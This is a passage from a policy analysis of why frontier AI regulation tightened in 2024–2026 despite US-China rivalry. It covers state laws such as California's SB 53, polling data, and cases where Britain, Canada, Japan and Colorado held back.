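Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more sceptical. It scored the law, SB 53, against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement with them. Its main objection is that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do, but preventing a catastrophe requires proof that they can do it and have done it. The dispute is mostly about whether stricter rules will follow, since the two positions are compatible if they do.

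Illinois enacted its yearly audit requirement just over nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. California is now preparing for audits too. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out the AI audits that companies need to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). CSIS found that the draft federal Great American AI Act used the same core requirements as the state laws and added independent verification.

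Disclosure laws may also reduce companies' resistance to further rules. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, but then backed the New York and Illinois laws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Illinois's audit adds less work for a company that already has a framework, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed it.

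New York is the main counterexample. Its legislature passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but the state dropped it to match California's law, SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" in which its mild rules, once passed, became the standard for other states. SB 53 thus seems to have both helped Illinois go further and given New York a reason to do less.

Companies' disclosures under SB 53 have also had little influence so far on the stricter proposals. California's push for audits and emergency shutdowns followed the break-ins of July 2026, which SB 53 did not require anyone to report.

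The published frameworks have been more useful. Zhu used them to identify a weakness in the law and proposed that a company revising its framework be required to list every material change and state whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. Under the code, the EU's AI Office already receives each new version within five business days, so it could check the signatories' changes without a new law.

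## Why did rules tighten while rivalry continued?

Rules most plausibly tightened because they put little burden on the leading AI companies and came mostly from governments whose markets those companies do not want to leave. Public worry, electoral ambition and state lawmakers' distance from defence policy probably helped. None of these five explanations fits every case, and they do not rule out the weaker claim that rivalry holds back some rules. British and American officials have openly cited the race between the United States and China when they held back a rule.

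### Incidents and public opinion

If visible harm drove the tightening, new rules should follow incidents. The rules on children's chatbots came after several teenagers' deaths. Between the AI break-ins of July 2026 and the end of November, California's advisers proposed emergency shutdown powers, the EU questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the British and Japanese governments drafted new powers over AI companies.

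But lawmakers passed the main frontier-model rules before the break-ins, in response to warnings about disasters that had not happened. The EU and South Korea passed theirs in 2024, California and New York in 2025, and the Illinois legislature in May 2026.

Polls suggest that most Americans wanted stricter rules throughout this period, even when pollsters mentioned the drawbacks. The table shows four polls on that trade-off. The figures come from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), Balara (2025) of Fox News, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* by Swartz of the polling firm Change Research.

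| Poll | What the question asked people to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive globally | A majority for stricter rules |
| Gallup, September 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80 percent for keeping rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent for care, 20 percent for speed |
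| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |

The wording probably raised some of these numbers, since few people would reject a "careful approach". But plainer questions produced similar answers. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". Even among Republicans, 53 percent chose "too little". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one.

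Voters care about the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat, and 22 percent said not too or not at all. Fifty-four percent of Republicans gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Change Research also found majority support for slowing China's AI development. Still, most voters put safety ahead of the race when they had to choose between them.

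However, public opinion changed too little to explain the timing. The House passed its ten-year ban on state AI regulation two months after the first of these polls, and Illinois passed its law a month after the last. A national majority also cannot explain why Illinois acted and most other states did not.

### Markets that companies cannot leave

California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers met them because the state had too many buyers to lose. Some then had a reason to support the same limits elsewhere, because building one kind of car is cheaper and a wider rule would also bind their competitors. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this spread of strict rules the "California effect", the opposite of a race to the bottom.

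Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide although only the EU requires it. She argues that this depends on five conditions:

1. The market is large.
2. Its regulators have the skill and the power to enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
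5. Companies find it hard or expensive to make a different version for each market.

AI meets the fifth condition only in part. A company can limit AI content labels and age checks to places where the law requires them. It can also withhold a product from a market, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities can use the results everywhere, and it cannot make the model's training safer for Europeans alone. Safety duties on frontier models are therefore harder to confine to one place than labeling rules are.

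If this explanation is right, large markets should regulate first, and smaller ones should hold back for fear of losing companies or products. The EU, California and Britain fit this pattern well. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected an AI law because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made a related point in June 2025, saying Canada would not "regulate alone to stifle innovation" (Hemmadi, 2025).

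Market size only partly explains which governments tightened their rules. A large market lets a government regulate without losing access to AI products, but the government must also want to regulate. South Korea regulated early with an economy about half the size of Britain's. The US federal government is an even clearer exception, because it governs the largest market and loosened its rules.

### Rules that leading companies could afford

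Rules may have tightened despite rivalry because legislators kept provisions that were easy to comply with and dropped the more burdensome ones. This is roughly what happened to the frontier-model laws. California and New York kept the duty to publish a safety framework, which most leading developers already had, and dropped the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws. The EU delayed duties that would have burdened thousands of ordinary companies, while those for a few model developers began on time.

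A company can even gain from a rule that is cheap to follow if the rule also binds less careful competitors. In the Verasight poll, 43 percent of Americans said that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said mainly to protect the public.

California's second law on children's chatbots, SB 1119, and Illinois's yearly audit are harder to explain this way, because both add real costs.

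Low cost is also partly a result of the political process. SB 53 costs little because lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the fines. If they did so because they feared that a stricter law would help China, then the low cost is an example of the weak claim.

### Lawmakers with no responsibility for national security

State legislators can focus on harm from chatbots or bioweapons without having to answer for a Chinese lead in AI, because they do not command an army or negotiate with Beijing. If this matters, we would expect states to tighten their rules while national governments loosen theirs.

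The American record largely fits this pattern. Three states passed frontier-model laws after the president had repealed the federal reporting duty, and eight members of Congress intervened over California's SB 1047. The EU fits less closely, because the national governments that control its members' armed forces also had to approve the AI Act.

Countries can adopt binding AI rules despite geopolitical rivalry. South Korea passed its AI act while facing a nuclear-armed neighbour, and China, one of the two main rivals, also has binding national AI rules.

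Responsibility for security can also lead officials to want more control over AI. Trump's order of June 2026 created a classified test of how well models can hack. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Shortly afterwards, Reynolds said that it should not be a legal duty. They disagreed although both serve a national government, so an official's role matters as well as the level of government.

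### Electoral gain

If politicians regulate AI to win votes, the rules should come from both parties, when regulation is popular and elections are near. The chatbot laws fit this explanation best, since conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats sponsored them. Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies five weeks before the midterm elections. Newsom, who ordered proposals for stricter rules that same month, is a likely presidential candidate.

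Polls suggest that politicians can win votes by supporting AI safety rules, or at least lose few. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a large survey in politically contested areas, where voters strongly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The institute favours stronger rules, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ten-year ban on state regulation suggests that politicians read public opinion similarly.

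However, people can support a rule in a poll without giving it much weight when they vote. AI was rarely a leading issue in the midterms, whereas companies and their investors care a great deal about AI rules and donate accordingly. Electoral gain also does little to explain the European Commission's actions, since the officials who enforce the AI Act don't stand for election.

### When officials cite the race

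All five explanations are about why rules tightened. Testing the weak claim means looking for cases where officials dropped a measure and named the rival country as the reason.

On 6 December 2026, Reynolds told the BBC that a law would be a problem if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models", and that much of the race was about competition between the US and China. Officials also feared that if Britain created a regulator, its AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, could lose early access to American systems, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as objecting more generally that dealing with those risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

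In this account, Britain depends on products from a country that is competing with China, and it fears that a strict law would interrupt the supply. Rivalry between two powers can therefore weaken the rules of a third country that isn't competing. The fear may be exaggerated, since American companies still sell their models in the EU, where the rules are stricter, although the EU is a much bigger market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

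Most other decisions to hold back or weaken a rule came with a different explanation.

| Decision | Reason officials gave | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trump shelves his testing order, May 2026 | Protecting the lead over China | Rivalry |
| Britain rejects an AI law, December 2026 | Keeping access to frontier models | Rivalry, through dependence on American companies |
| South Korea keeps duties light, 2025 | Promoting its AI industry | Competitiveness |
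| The EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2026 | Late technical standards | Practical problems, with some concern for competitiveness |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Poor targeting and harm to innovation | Concern for local industry |
| California narrows SB 53, 2025 | "Opposition concerns" | Industry lobbying |
| New York narrows the RAISE Act, 2026 | Vague wording | Legal caution, possibly federal pressure |

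An appeal to competitiveness is weaker evidence than a named rival, because a government might make the same appeal to help its companies sell more cars or medicines. Lobbying is weaker still, since companies resist costly rules with or without a race. It would support the weak claim only if legislators had ignored the companies until the companies mentioned China. We can't check this from lobbying records, because US disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent, but not the arguments it used.

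Officials' statements can also mislead about their motives. Swartz writes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, have argued that regulation puts the American lead at risk. Some politicians who use this argument may have other reasons for opposing rules, such as loyalty to donors or a general dislike of regulation. And a governor might worry about China without mentioning it in a veto message.

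The direct evidence for the weak claim therefore comes mainly from two national governments. Even that evidence is limited, because Trump later signed a nearly identical order and Reynolds gave reasons besides the race. No equally direct evidence has emerged from the three states with frontier-model laws, although those laws lost more provisions than Trump's order did.

### Places that held back or retreated

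A list of tightened rules proves little, because anyone who looks only for tightening will find it. Britain, Canada, Japan and Colorado had the chance to adopt or keep strict AI rules and did not, although the three countries have since begun to move toward them.

**Britain.** The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British rules. For example, the government cannot demand access to a model, developers do not have to report incidents, and no official can halt a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation.

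The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation first and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get one (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Yet it has also sought new powers at home. In October 2026 it said it would examine how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would consider stronger protections through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That month it also proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain substantial powers over AI companies despite rejecting an AI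 law. The government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

The Canadian government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in early 2025, before Parliament passed it. The national AI strategy published in June 2026 includes no plan for a comprehensive AI law, and the law firm Miller Thomson considers the act unlikely to return under it. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had complained that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) defends the decision not to copy the EU's AI Act, which he thinks has failed to catch on elsewhere, but criticises the strategy for leaving out clear transparency requirements.

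Six days after publishing the strategy, the government introduced an online safety bill that also covers AI chatbots. Its official explanation, the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, argues that voluntary action by companies "has not kept pace" with online harms. A new regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). The regulator was still a proposal in September. On AI safety more broadly, Canada has sought international action. On 3 December Solomon called for countries to set up a global AI safety board quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

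Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act lets the government investigate and advise AI companies, but sets no penalties. The title of Clifford Chance's April 2026 legal briefing, *Still No Fines, Still No Mandates*, remained accurate in early December.

In November 2026 a Japanese government working group proposed requiring companies that offer highly capable AI to take safety measures and report to the state. The proposal covers models that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it includes foreign companies, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). A company would face penalties only for failing to report or for defying an order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum at 100 million yen, or about $628,000, for a business and a year in prison for an individual.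 The fine is small for a leading developer but about 30 times the maximum in South Korea.

Japan's shift fits poorly with the strong claim. In its July 2026 national AI plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) cited "intensifying development competition" between the US and China as part of its case for adopting AI faster, but four months later the government was planning penalties.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They replaced it in May 2026. The new law drops companies' duty to prevent discrimination by their AI systems (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It keeps some consumer rights and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado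 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The pressure on Colorado's original law was mostly local. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that the law would make companies avoid doing business in the state. This resembles a race to the bottom, with Colorado competing against other American states rather than China.

California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea have passed safety requirements for the most powerful AI models, but Britain, Canada, Japan, Colorado and the US federal government had none in force or scheduled in early December 2026.

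### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

California has a huge market, no responsibility for national defence, worried voters, an ambitious governor and a frontier-model law that companies could afford. All five explanations fit it, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Cases that differ in only one important respect would be more useful:

- **Politicians who move from a state legislature to Congress.** They keep many of the same voters but gain responsibility for national security. If they become more hostile to AI rules after moving, that responsibility probably matters.
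- **Legislators who cannot run again.** If they support AI rules as often as colleagues seeking re-election, votes are probably not the main motive. Many of them run for another office, however, so the comparison would be imperfect.
- **Drafts written before and after a shock.** In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made the race look much closer. If legislators weakened pending bills soon afterwards, and not in other months, rivalry would be a likely cause. The break-ins of July 2026 allow a similar test of the effect of incidents.
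- **Costly safety rules for industries with no international race.** A legislature that weakens those just as much was probably not thinking about China when it weakened its AI bill.

Two bills in California's next session will allow a comparison between rules that burden AI companies to different degrees. AB 1 would put outside evaluators into AI labs, and SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. The same legislators will consider both in the same year. If they pass AB 1 and reject SB 27, the result will support the explanation that rules tightened because they placed little burden on companies. It will also support the weak claim, because someone afraid of China would reject a limit on research. In that case, the arguments legislators make in committee might be more informative than their votes.

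Researchers also need to choose their cases without knowing whether the rules tightened. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, would be a reasonable starting point. For each jurisdiction, including the many where nothing changed, they could score the rules in 2024 and 2026 for coverage, duties, outside verification, sanctions and enforcement.

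Ten jurisdictions are too few for this kind of analysis. If each of the five explanations is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and ten jurisdictions can cover at most ten of them. The cases also influence one another. New York rewrote its law to match California's, Illinois borrowed from both, and South Korea adopted California's compute threshold. The three state laws are therefore closer to one decision with two variations than to three independent ones.

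Rivalry is the hardest factor to isolate. The United States and China have competed over AI throughout the years since 2024, so there is no year without rivalry for comparison. The intensity of competition varies between countries and over time, but the countries most involved also have the largest AI companies, which have the most money to spend on lobbying. A weak rule in those countries could therefore result from either rivalry or lobbying.
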